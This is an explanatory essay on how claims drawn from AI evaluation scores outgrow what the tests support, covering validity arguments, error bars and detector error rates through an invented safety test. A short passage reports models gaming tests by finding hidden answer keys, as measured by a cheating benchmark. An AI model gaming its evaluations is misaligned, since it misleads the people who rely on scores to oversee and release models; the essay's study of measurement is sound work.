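# Scope Creep in AI Evaluations and How to State What a Score Supports

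## What a score records and how a claim outgrows it

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of inputs, judges the outputs and summarises the judgements as a number. Developers use these numbers to decide whether a model is ready for release, and customers use them to choose between products. Regulators have begun to rely on them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, expect benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing models, to strongly influence which general-purpose models officials classify as carrying systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. All these people usually receive a sentence about the number, such as "the model is safe", which may cover far more than the test did.

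Scope creep occurs when people widen the claim they attach to an evaluation without evidence for the wider claim. A claim's scope is the system, set of cases, conditions of use, outcome and period it applies to. Any of these can expand beyond what was tested while the score stays the same. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), which proposes a format for documenting evaluations, gives the example of a test that measures mathematical problem-solving rigorously but provides no evidence about creative writing.

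### The parts of an evaluation

The same invented example appears throughout. Assistant A is a chat model. On a single date, a tester sends it 400 requests for harmful help, all in English and all single-turn (one message with no follow-up). The tester uses the developer's API (application programming interface), which programmers use to build on a model, rather than the app that ordinary users open. One detector then labels the 400 responses and flags 8 of them (2.0%) as harmful.

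The 400 requests are the *items*. They are a sample of the many requests the tester could have written, and how the tester picked them limits what the result can show about the rest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that more than a quarter took at least some items from whatever material was easy to get. It gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because calculators are banned. A good score on AIME therefore does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

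The items test a *system configuration*, which consists of the model version, prompt, settings, tools, surrounding software and *provider* (the organisation that serves the model to users). A model's name identifies only part of this configuration. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI found one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. The named model may not even have produced every answer. In some tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered when Fable 5 refused. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis counted the substitute's answers in its score, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure.

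The *output* is what the system returns, which is a piece of text for Assistant A and might be a program or a finished document in other cases. A *detector* labels the output. It can be a keyword rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person, and its labels cover only what it examines. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that if a scorer checks that a script runs but ignores the state the script leaves the computer in, the score is no evidence about that state.

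A *metric* is a fixed rule that turns the labels into a number, and a *score* is the number it gives for one configuration on one set of items. Assistant A's metric is flagged responses divided by all responses. A tester who counted unflagged responses instead would get 98.0% from the same labels, which sounds more favorable.

The score then goes on *display*, in a table, a press release or a *dashboard* (any page that shows many scores together). Finally, someone makes a *claim*, a statement based on the score. Claims tend to name a *construct*, the ability or property that the test's designers want to measure, and people often disagree about how to define it. Among the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review that define their construct, 47.8% use a contested definition. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested term.

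Everything up to the score happens once, on the test date. People can change the display and the claim for years afterwards without rerunning the test.

### From 8 flags in 400 to "safe"

The narrowest true claim about Assistant A is this:

> On the test date, Assistant A responded to 400 single-turn English requests for harmful help, sent through its developer's API. One detector flagged 8 of the responses (2.0%).

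The sentence is clumsy, but the word "flagged" has to stay because the test records what the detector did. It doesn't establish whether the 8 responses were actually harmful or the other 392 harmless. Shorter versions read better, but each adds an inference that needs its own evidence.

| Wider claim | What it adds to the test |
|---|---|
| "Assistant A rarely helps with harm" | Treats flags as a true count of harmful help, and extends 400 single messages on one date to all harmful requests, including long conversations, at any time |
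| "Assistant A is safe in the app" | Moves to another system configuration, which may have its own prompt, filters and tools |
| "Assistant A is safe in every language" | Adds every request in a language other than English, of which the test had none |
| "Assistant A is safe" | Drops every remaining limit and takes in outcomes that the detector never looked for, such as false medical advice or leaks of private data |

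Calling a model "safe" also requires a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, which can't be read off the score. Eight flags in 400 may be acceptable for rude jokes but alarming for instructions to make a weapon. As Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic similarly conceded in November 2026 that when it announces that a model is safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built.

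The wider claims may still be true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test much like Assistant A's, with single-turn harmful requests in seven languages, and its results illustrate two of the inferences. Through the API, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), 94.67% of responses were harmless. On claude.ai, the company's consumer app, 99.53% were harmless with a near-final version of the production system prompt. Someone who had seen only the API result and claimed that the app did at least as well would have been right, but would have had no grounds for the claim.

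On child safety, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single-turn harmful requests through the API. In multi-turn tests, where a simulated user steers towards harm over several messages, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of conversations. Anthropic grades the conversations by a separate rubric, so the gap does not isolate the effect of a longer exchange, but it is too large for the first figure to serve as a forecast of the second. These figures also come from runs without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, which further limits their scope.

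### Other ways a score can mislead

Several other faults leave a reader believing more than the evidence supports, and people easily confuse them with scope creep. Any of them can occur even when the claim stays narrow.

*Leaked test data*, or contamination, means that test items were in a model's training data, so the model may be recalling answers. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because of contamination concerns, OpenAI then built another test from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities, according to *path to astra*. Astra's score on ExploitBench is a fact whether or not the items had leaked, but a leak would undermine the inference that Astra would perform similarly on new items of the same kind.

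*Gaming the test* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for instance by finding a hidden answer key. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety built a benchmark called CheatBench to measure how often models do this. Its index put the probability of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A developer whose model found the answer key could still accurately report how many tasks the model passed under that checker.

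*Sampling error* comes from chance in which items are included in the test. If the 400 requests are a random draw from a larger pool of similar requests, the flag rate for the whole pool could plausibly lie between about 1.0% and 3.9% (a 95% confidence interval by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions). That interval applies only to the same pool, API and detector. Testing 40,000 more English requests would make it much narrower but would tell the tester nothing more about Hindi. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

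*Fabrication* means that someone invented the result or altered the count. A record can also be false by accident, and in either case even the narrowest claim based on it is wrong. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, report that their own testing software logged every script failure as a success because of a mismatch between two of its components.

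Suppose that Assistant A's test has none of these faults. The requests are new, the model took no shortcuts, the sample is large enough and the counts are accurate. The score still doesn't support the claim "safe in every language." New test items and more careful counting fix a faulty score, but fixing scope creep requires either a narrower claim or a new test of whatever the claim added.

### How general claims became normal

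Early benchmarks had practical uses. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace them to the 1960s, when buyers ran the same program on several computers to decide which to purchase. From the mid-1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted a similar arrangement, with public training data, a common task and a referee who scored the entries. Each test had to match one job, and people could check whether it did.

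Raji and colleagues object to later benchmarks that researchers presented as measures of general ability, but not to benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. Their two main examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks. GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and cut the list partly for practical reasons such as licensing. That procedure does not ensure that the remaining tasks cover what understanding a language involves. ImageNet's photographs come disproportionately from a few countries, with 45% from the United States and about 1% from China. Raji and colleagues argue that a bigger dataset would not solve the problem, because any dataset is finite and someone has chosen its contents.

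Companies stretched the claims further in their marketing. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, accept that when two models are far apart in overall competence, a large and consistent benchmark gap is often a reasonable shorthand for a difference in ability. The shorthand fails when developers have optimised for the benchmark and then treat the score as sufficient evidence for a broad claim.

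Shibaev and colleagues use Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese coding model, to show how a claim grows. Its developers reported results on eight coding-related tasks, five of which involved resolving reported issues in existing software, and described them as exceptional performance in coding and in agentic work, where a model acts through tools. An independent blog then cited one result, 67% on the issue-resolution benchmark SWE-bench against 54.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and declared that Chinese models were winning. Each step is understandable on its own. The researchers call the difference between what the tests measured and what people conclude the "meaning gap".

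*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) judged that the mismatch between metrics and claims had worsened since Raji and colleagues wrote, as developers claimed general intelligence based on many limited tests. Researchers who study questionable research practices (habits that mislead readers without amounting to fraud) now use the term *reification* for making general claims from narrow benchmarks. The word ordinarily means treating an abstraction as a concrete thing.

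Academic papers often make claims about more than they tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of papers that test language models, estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. Only 18.4% of the full texts give the date of the evaluation, so readers of most of the papers cannot tell what period a result applies to.

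Scope creep can also make a system look worse than the evidence warrants. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study of GPT-4o mini, a small model that was outdated by 2026, with its tools and web search switched off. The abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports this as a failure of AI. Gringras and Salahshoor leave open whether a stronger model would have passed. The study didn't test one, so it doesn't support a claim about AI in general.

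A claim can also drift from what a score supports when someone relabels what the benchmark measures. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines 139 model releases from 2025. The creators of LiveCodeBench describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of release announcements presented it that way. Some developers listed it under reasoning, and xAI, the maker of Grok, moved it from coding to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

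### Four additions that widen a claim

A team can exaggerate without meaning to. Often it adds something to an evaluation, perhaps for good reasons, and its claim becomes broader as well.

- **Detectors.** If a second detector finds nothing new among Assistant A's responses, readers may conclude that the other 392 are harmless, although both detectors could miss the same harm.
- **Benchmarks.** Several tests can feed one composite score, and people often read a ranking on such a score as broad superiority even where the evidence is narrow, as *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) observes.
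- **Providers.** When another company or another app starts to serve Assistant A, the old 2.0% travels with the name to a system that the tester never ran.
- **Dashboards.** A page with hundreds of scores has room for "2.0%" but seldom for "English, single-turn, API, one date", unless its makers put a scope label, a short fixed statement of what the test covered, beside the number.

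## The steps between a score and a claim

Getting from 8 flags in 400 to "Assistant A is safe" takes several inferences, and each needs different evidence. Examiners faced this problem long before AI developers did. A medical school, for example, watches a student perform a procedure on a dummy and then has to decide whether to let the student perform it on patients. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), a standard work on educational testing, Kane asks testers to write out the whole argument from the responses to the final use, including the assumptions, and then judge whether the argument is complete and the assumptions are plausible. On this view, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, not to the test in general.

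Kane usually divides the argument into four inferences. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) describes them for medical educators, along with the evidence relevant to each. The table applies the four inferences to Assistant A.

| Inference | What it assumes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The detector flagged the harmful responses and no others | How the tester wrote and tried out the labelling rule, and how well any human raters were trained |
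| Generalisation | Other requests of the same kind would draw flags at a similar rate | How the tester chose the requests, and how many there were |
| Extrapolation | The result carries over to real use, such as long conversations in the app | Results from real use, or from tests that imitate it closely |
| Decision | This level of performance is a good reason to release the model | What happens to people if the developer releases it, and if it doesn't |

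Kane offered the four as examples and not as a checklist, as *The interpretation-use argument* notes. A real argument may need more steps.

### Scoring

A tester can check Assistant A's labels by having people read a sample of the responses, including some of the 392 that the detector passed. For computer code, the tester can also write outputs designed to fool the grader.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how the software company Cognition tested the graders for a benchmark of AI-written code. Each task's author plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a wrong solution past the grader. The author also writes a correct solution that looks nothing like the reference answer, to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it. Finally, they write four solutions of different quality and check that the scores spread out between 0 and 100%.

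This is good evidence about scoring, but Lu and colleagues claim more. They first say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than one rival, SWE-Bench Pro. Later they use the 81% figure for all misclassifications, compared with "other leading benchmarks", and conclude that FrontierCode gives the most accurate ranking available. Accurate grading alone can't establish that, because a ranking also depends on which tasks the models attempted.

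### Generalising to more items of the same kind

Suppose that all of Assistant A's labels are right. The tester now wants to say something about similar English requests that nobody sent. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that are jointly sufficient for this inference:

- The items are independent of the model, which rules out training the model on them.
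- The items are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- There are enough of them for the average to settle near its true value.

Weaker versions of these conditions can suffice, though sometimes with a much wider margin of error. The second condition is hard to meet in safety tests because nobody has a complete list of harmful requests to draw from. If Assistant A's tester had come up with 40 requests and worded each one ten ways, the 400 items would provide much less information than 400 different requests.

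Even with a proper random sample, "accuracy" can mean two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology report NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes them. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The same average can estimate both, but the error bars differ because the estimate of generalized accuracy has an extra source of uncertainty, the choice of questions.

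In an extreme version of Assistant A, 8 of the 400 requests always produce a flagged response and the other 392 never do. Rerunning the test would give 8 flags every time, so the rate on these 400 requests is exactly 2.0%, with no error bar. But another 400 requests from the same pool might include 5 that always produce a flagged response, or 14, so the plausible range for the whole pool is still about 1.0% to 3.9%.

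In the other version, every request in the pool has the same 2% chance of producing a flagged response. The tester's choice of requests therefore doesn't matter, and all the uncertainty comes from variation in the model's replies. After a single run, the two rates are equally uncertain, and repeated runs reduce the uncertainty in both.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a tester runs *n* items *k* times each. Let *W* be the average variance in the result when the model gets the same item again, and let *B* be the variance in the true rate from item to item. The squared standard errors are then:

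- for the fixed items, *W* / (*nk*);
- for the wider population, *B* / *n* + *W* / (*nk*).

More runs shrink only the term with *W*, so the tester needs more items to shrink *B* / *n*. If the first version of Assistant A went through its 400 requests ten times, it would collect 80 flags in 4,000 responses. Treating these as 4,000 separate requests would give a range of 1.6% to 2.5%. That is far too narrow for the pool, because there are still only 400 requests.

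Keller and colleagues ran 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully say that its model beat another on GPQA Diamond, but would lack evidence that its model is better at similar questions in general.

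How much the error bars differ depends on the test. The models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent when repeating a question, but their success varied more between questions. Choosing different questions would therefore tend to change the table score more. Keller and colleagues estimate these components with a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that gives each question its own difficulty. This method often produces narrower error bars than simple averaging but requires more assumptions about the data.

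Neither kind of error bar covers everything that could have gone differently. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), standard confidence intervals ignore variation from the wording of the prompt, the model's temperature (a setting for how random its output is) and the choice of judge model. Collecting more data makes the problem worse. If an equally sensible wording of Assistant A's requests would have produced a 3.5% flag rate, the interval from 400 requests would include that figure. With 40,000 requests in the original wording and the same 2.0% rate, the interval would shrink to about 1.9% to 2.1%, and the tester would confidently exclude a result that a small rewording could produce.

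### Extrapolating to other tasks

A larger sample doesn't help when the claim concerns a different kind of task from the one tested. Supporting that claim requires comparing the test results with results on the other task.

The evaluation organisation METR made such a comparison for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in open-source software. The benchmark's automated grader runs tests on each patch, the code change a model proposes. In a real project, a maintainer reads the proposed change, called a pull request (PR), and decides whether to merge it into the main code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. They weren't told which patches came from AI.

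Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would count as 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

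The reasons for rejection belong to different steps of Kane's argument. Some patches passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. These are scoring failures, because the grader labelled the patches wrongly. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The grader labelled those correctly for what it tests, and the mistake would be to read "passes the tests" as "ready to merge". The 24 points combine both kinds of failure.

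METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks. Subtracting 24 points from a current SWE-bench score would therefore be a mistaken way to predict how often maintainers will merge a model's work. The study is good evidence that the benchmark score and the merge rate can differ widely, but weaker evidence of how much they differ for any other model or project.

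A test can also support a claim about merging if it includes the maintainers' standards. FrontierCode does this, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) extends it to larger changes and more projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria, some of which are "blockers", meaning that failing them would stop a merge. Other criteria cover what a careful programmer would infer. For example, if the prompt mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug occurs in a related part, the model should fix both.

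At the benchmark's launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. The score is a weighted total of criteria, not the share of the model's changes that a maintainer would merge. A solution that fails any blocker gets zero, and one that clears them all can still lose marks for style, so the share that clears every blocker must be at least as high as the score.

Concluding that a solution would be merged because it clears the blockers takes a further inference. Automated tests and language models apply the criteria, so no maintainer reads each solution. Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any change that meets the criteria. This needs checking against real merge decisions, because METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had accepted.

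The benchmark's version also matters. SWE-2, a model, came third of eight on FrontierCode 1.1 with 50.0%, and sixth of the same eight on version 2.0 with 23.9%. Both versions are meant to measure mergeable code. Cognition changed the projects, the size of the tasks and the strictness of the criteria together, so we can't tell from the scores which change hurt SWE-2 most.

### When the claim names an ability

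People often infer an ability from a model's score on one task, then use that ability to predict how the model will do on another. For example, they reason that a model scored well on legal questions, so it is good at legal reasoning, so it will write good legal memos. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure.

A benchmark can give stable results without measuring the ability it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change from one run to the next. Its items come from a popular programming tutorial, and the top models are those that trained on the tutorial, so the benchmark reliably measures memorisation of particular solutions.

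The difficulty goes beyond leaked items. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains it with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if first examined before a certain date and blue if first examined later. The observations fit both descriptions equally well, but the descriptions imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

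A high score on legal questions that come with the relevant texts is consistent with both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at answering legal questions when someone supplies the text". More questions in the same format can't distinguish between these claims, but a test in which the model has to find the law itself could.

Reynolds also reports a test of this kind of inference by Jung and colleagues (2026), who gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure human attitudes. The scores were related much as theory predicts. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But the models ranked differently when judged by their behaviour in matched tasks, and for sexism and racism, models with higher questionnaire scores tended to show less prejudice in those tasks. A buyer who used the questionnaires to choose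 the least prejudiced model could have chosen one of those that behaved with the most prejudice.

Olawale Salaudeen and three co-authors offer policymakers a simpler check in Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025). They suggest asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. They also distinguish a *criterion*, which a tester can measure directly, from a *construct*, which a tester can't. Accuracy at arithmetic, a criterion, is good evidence that someone can use a model as a calculator but little evidence of intelligence, which is a construct.

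Their main example is GPQA, which they regard as a respected test. People overreach when they treat scores on its multiple-choice science questions as proof of general reasoning. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks found many weaknesses in the tests themselves, including contested definitions and items chosen for convenience. A claim can therefore fail the third question because the test is poor or because people read too much into a good one.

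If the answer to the third question is no, Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure is to narrow the inference to what the evidence supports and then validate the narrower inference the same way. For Assistant A, that means replacing "safe" with a statement about flagged responses to single-turn English requests.

### Deciding

A measurement can be accurate and relevant and still be a poor basis for a decision. Cook and Hatala's example is the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test. It is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening. Levels are often high in men without cancer, which leads to needless biopsies and anxiety, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't improve the outcome. The test is still useful for monitoring the disease in men already diagnosed.

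For Assistant A, the equivalent evidence would show what people could do with the harmful responses and which model they would use if the developer didn't release this one. The 400 requests provide no evidence on either question and can't determine how much harm is tolerable. Cook and Hatala add that riskier decisions require more and better evidence, so a result that justifies a small trial may not justify a release to millions of people.

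### Supported steps that do not join up

The evidence for different steps often comes from different organisations. For example, a developer tests the model, a software company builds a product on it, and a law firm studies how well its lawyers check the product's drafts. Reynolds's central point is that joining two well-supported inferences may not produce a well-supported argument, because the conclusion of the first may differ from the premise of the second.

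To check this, Reynolds describes the end of one inference and the start of the next with five fields: object, population, conditions, outcome and period. Each field must match, or someone must supply evidence that the difference doesn't matter. The population is the rule that determines which cases count, so a shared label such as "legal tasks" isn't enough to establish a match. The table uses Reynolds's example to compare a legal benchmark with a claim about a law firm's finished memos.

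| Field | Benchmark result | Claim about the firm's memos |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a model | The model with its legal database, prompts and reviewing lawyers |
| Population | New questions written from set templates | Two kinds of research request from the firm's records |
| Conditions | The benchmark's prompt, settings, tools and scorer | The firm's database and review instructions |
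| Outcome | Whether the answer is correct | Whether a serious defect remains in the final memo |
| Period | The test date | The next six months |

Reynolds then supposes that two results are true. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from an application that searches a legal database. A firm might conclude that its reviewed memos are almost always sound.

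Suppose that on 20% of requests the application misses a court decision that controls the answer. The benchmark couldn't have revealed this, since it supplied the texts. The lawyers don't notice either, because they check the citations in the draft but aren't required to search for missing ones. A fifth of the finished memos are defective, even though both original results remain true. Multiplying 90% by 99% gives 89.1%, but that number doesn't describe anything, because one percentage counts answers and the other counts fabricated citations.

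Sellers of legal research tools made a similar leap. Some advertised their products as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements), arguing that the tools drew on trusted legal databases. One promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues (2025), whose findings Reynolds reports, found that the companies had published no empirical evidence for these claims. When the researchers tested the products using a plan they had registered in advance, tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers on more than 60%. The products did use trusted databases, but the sellers had no observations showing how this affected the accuracy of the answers.

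### When all five fields match

A chain of inferences can also fail when both studies concern the same systems, requests and outcome. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and a second finds that reviewers catch 90% of the defects in those drafts. Together, these findings don't establish that review will leave only a tenth of the best system's small number of defects.

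Reynolds points out that this fails if the best systems make mistakes that are harder to spot. With invented numbers, suppose that two systems each draft memos for the same 1,000 requests:

| | Weaker system | Stronger system | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 430 | 20 | 450 (90%) |
| Defects left if reviewers caught 90% from each | 45 | 5 | 50 |
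| Defects actually left | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The weaker system mostly invents citations, which reviewers find easily. The stronger system mostly leaves out relevant cases, and nothing in the draft shows that they are missing. The 90% catch rate is correct overall, but applying it to the stronger system understates that system's remaining defects by a factor of six. In this example, the system with the better benchmark score produces worse finished memos.

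In Reynolds's notation, *B* is the benchmark result, *D* is the state of the draft and *Z* is the state of the final memo. The prediction requires

P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D*, *B*) × P(*D* | *B*),

with the sum running over the possible states of the draft. The first study provides P(*D* | *B*), the chance of a defective draft at a given score. The second provides only P(*Z* | *D*), the chance that a defect survives review when all the systems are pooled. Putting that in place of P(*Z* | *D*, *B*) is justified if, once the state of the draft is known, the benchmark score provides no further information about how review will go. Otherwise the prediction comes out right only if the errors happen to cancel.

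One objection is that the fields didn't really match, because the studies should have recorded "missing case" and "invented citation" as separate outcomes. Reynolds agrees that this would expose the problem and accepts it as a repair. But an evaluator has to suspect that the kind of defect matters before recording it, and comparing the original descriptions gives no hint of that. The repair also depends on the first study having kept its detailed results, since averaging may have erased the differences that the next study needs.

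### What this adds to Kane

Kane already asks whether an argument is complete, and an argument with a missing link isn't. Reynolds concedes that Kane's framework has room for these assumptions, and presents the five fields as a way to find them. Kane also warns that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, but this presupposes that the links form a chain. This is often in doubt when separate organisations produce the evidence and someone else assembles it later.

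Given that concession, the contribution is fairly modest. It is a procedure for applying Kane's theory, and its value depends on whether it catches errors that evaluators would otherwise miss. The legal advertising shows that companies make such errors, though Magesh and colleagues exposed that error by testing the products. Comparing the fields takes little enough effort to try before anyone runs a test, and it can show which test is missing.

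Sometimes it is easier to skip these steps and measure the outcome directly. A law firm that wants to know whether its reviewed memos are sound can take a sample of its own requests and count the defects in the finished memos. Reynolds works through such a study with invented results. The firm decides beforehand to accept a use only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of memos have a serious defect, and if no memo contains a citation that can't be traced to a source. On 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable, one memo has a serious defect after review and there are no untraceable citations. The 95% upper confidence limit on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the firm can accept that use. On 200 requests about how much notice an employer must give, 18 memos have serious defects and two untraceable citations remain after review, so the firm can't accept that use.

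The result doesn't show whether the benchmark predicts the firm's defects. The firm tested only one product, and its benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests, so the score can't explain why the notice memos went wrong more often. To find out whether the benchmark helps in choosing a product, the firm would have to run several products on the same requests and see whether the higher-scoring ones left fewer defects.

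## Adding detectors: what a flag and the absence of a flag show

Once a tester has saved Assistant A's 400 responses, running another detector over them takes little extra work because nobody has to query the model again. The tester can then add a new result to the report, such as "no privacy leaks flagged". How much that result shows depends on how often the detector is wrong and whether the 400 requests gave the model any chance to leak private data.

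### From a response to a flag

A keyword rule gives a yes or no for each response. Many classifiers and model judges give a score instead, and the tester chooses a *threshold*, the lowest score that counts as a flag. The open-source program garak, which scans language models for vulnerabilities, uses a default threshold of 0.5, according to its *Scan evaluation*. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful responses but also flags more harmless ones, so the number of flags can change even if the model and its responses stay the same.

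Two numbers describe a detector's errors at a given threshold. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it does not flag. Testers estimate both by having people label a sample of responses and comparing the labels with the flags. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute when harm is rare. If 5 of 400 responses are harmful, a detector that never flags anything is right 98.75% of the time.

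### Correcting the 2.0%

Suppose that Assistant A's detector has a sensitivity (*Se*) of 0.80 and a specificity (*Sp*) of 0.99. If θ is the true share of harmful responses, the expected flag rate *p* combines correct flags and false alarms:

*p* = *Se* × θ + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

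θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

For Assistant A, this is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.79, or about 1.3%. That is about 5 harmful responses among the 400. The detector would catch 4 of them and miss 1. It would also wrongly flag 4 of the 395 harmless responses, so half of its 8 flags would be false alarms.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models that grade other models' answers. It shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. With Assistant A's figures, the raw flag rate is too high when fewer than about 4.8% of responses are harmful, and too low when more are.

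At such a low flag rate, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. It would be 2.5% if the specificity were 1.00 instead of 0.99, zero at 0.98, and negative at 0.97. A tester therefore has to know the specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point, which takes many labelled responses.

Suppose people had labelled 100 harmful and 200 harmless responses from a separate sample, and the detector had flagged 80 of the harmful ones and 2 of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval, which allows for chance in both the test and the labelled sample, would then run from 0% to about 4.1%. The correction makes the estimate less biased, but it is still imprecise. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the harmless responses, so labelling more of those would help Assistant A's tester most.

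*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1. Using error rates from one model to correct another model's score assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on both.

When a detector's error rates don't carry over to new data, using them to correct a score can give an impossible result. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI tests, that measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The paper reports that the benchmark's automated judges missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. At those rates, the judges would flag 37.9% of responses even if every response were harmless, but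 on the benchmark itself they flagged only 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. Correcting that figure with the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true rate of harmful responses of about −42%.

The judges must therefore have made errors at different rates on the benchmark than on the human-labelled responses. Those 859 responses came from 15 original requests, whereas the benchmark used 264 requests and a different set of models. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, but consider the judges stable enough to compare models. The comparisons are valid only if the judges make similar errors on every model, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may not.

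### What zero flags can show

Now suppose that the tester runs a privacy detector, which looks for personal data, over Assistant A's 400 responses. It flags none.

If the true flag rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no flags in 400 independent responses would be (1 − *p*)^400. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/400, so the tester can be 95% confident that the flag rate is below 0.75%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials is called the *rule of three*.

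However, the detector may miss leaks. If its sensitivity is 0.60, the flag rate is at least 0.60 times the leak rate, so the leak rate is below 0.75% / 0.60 = 1.25%. With a sensitivity of 0.10, the bound would be 7.5%. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, the flag rate gives no upper bound on the leak rate.

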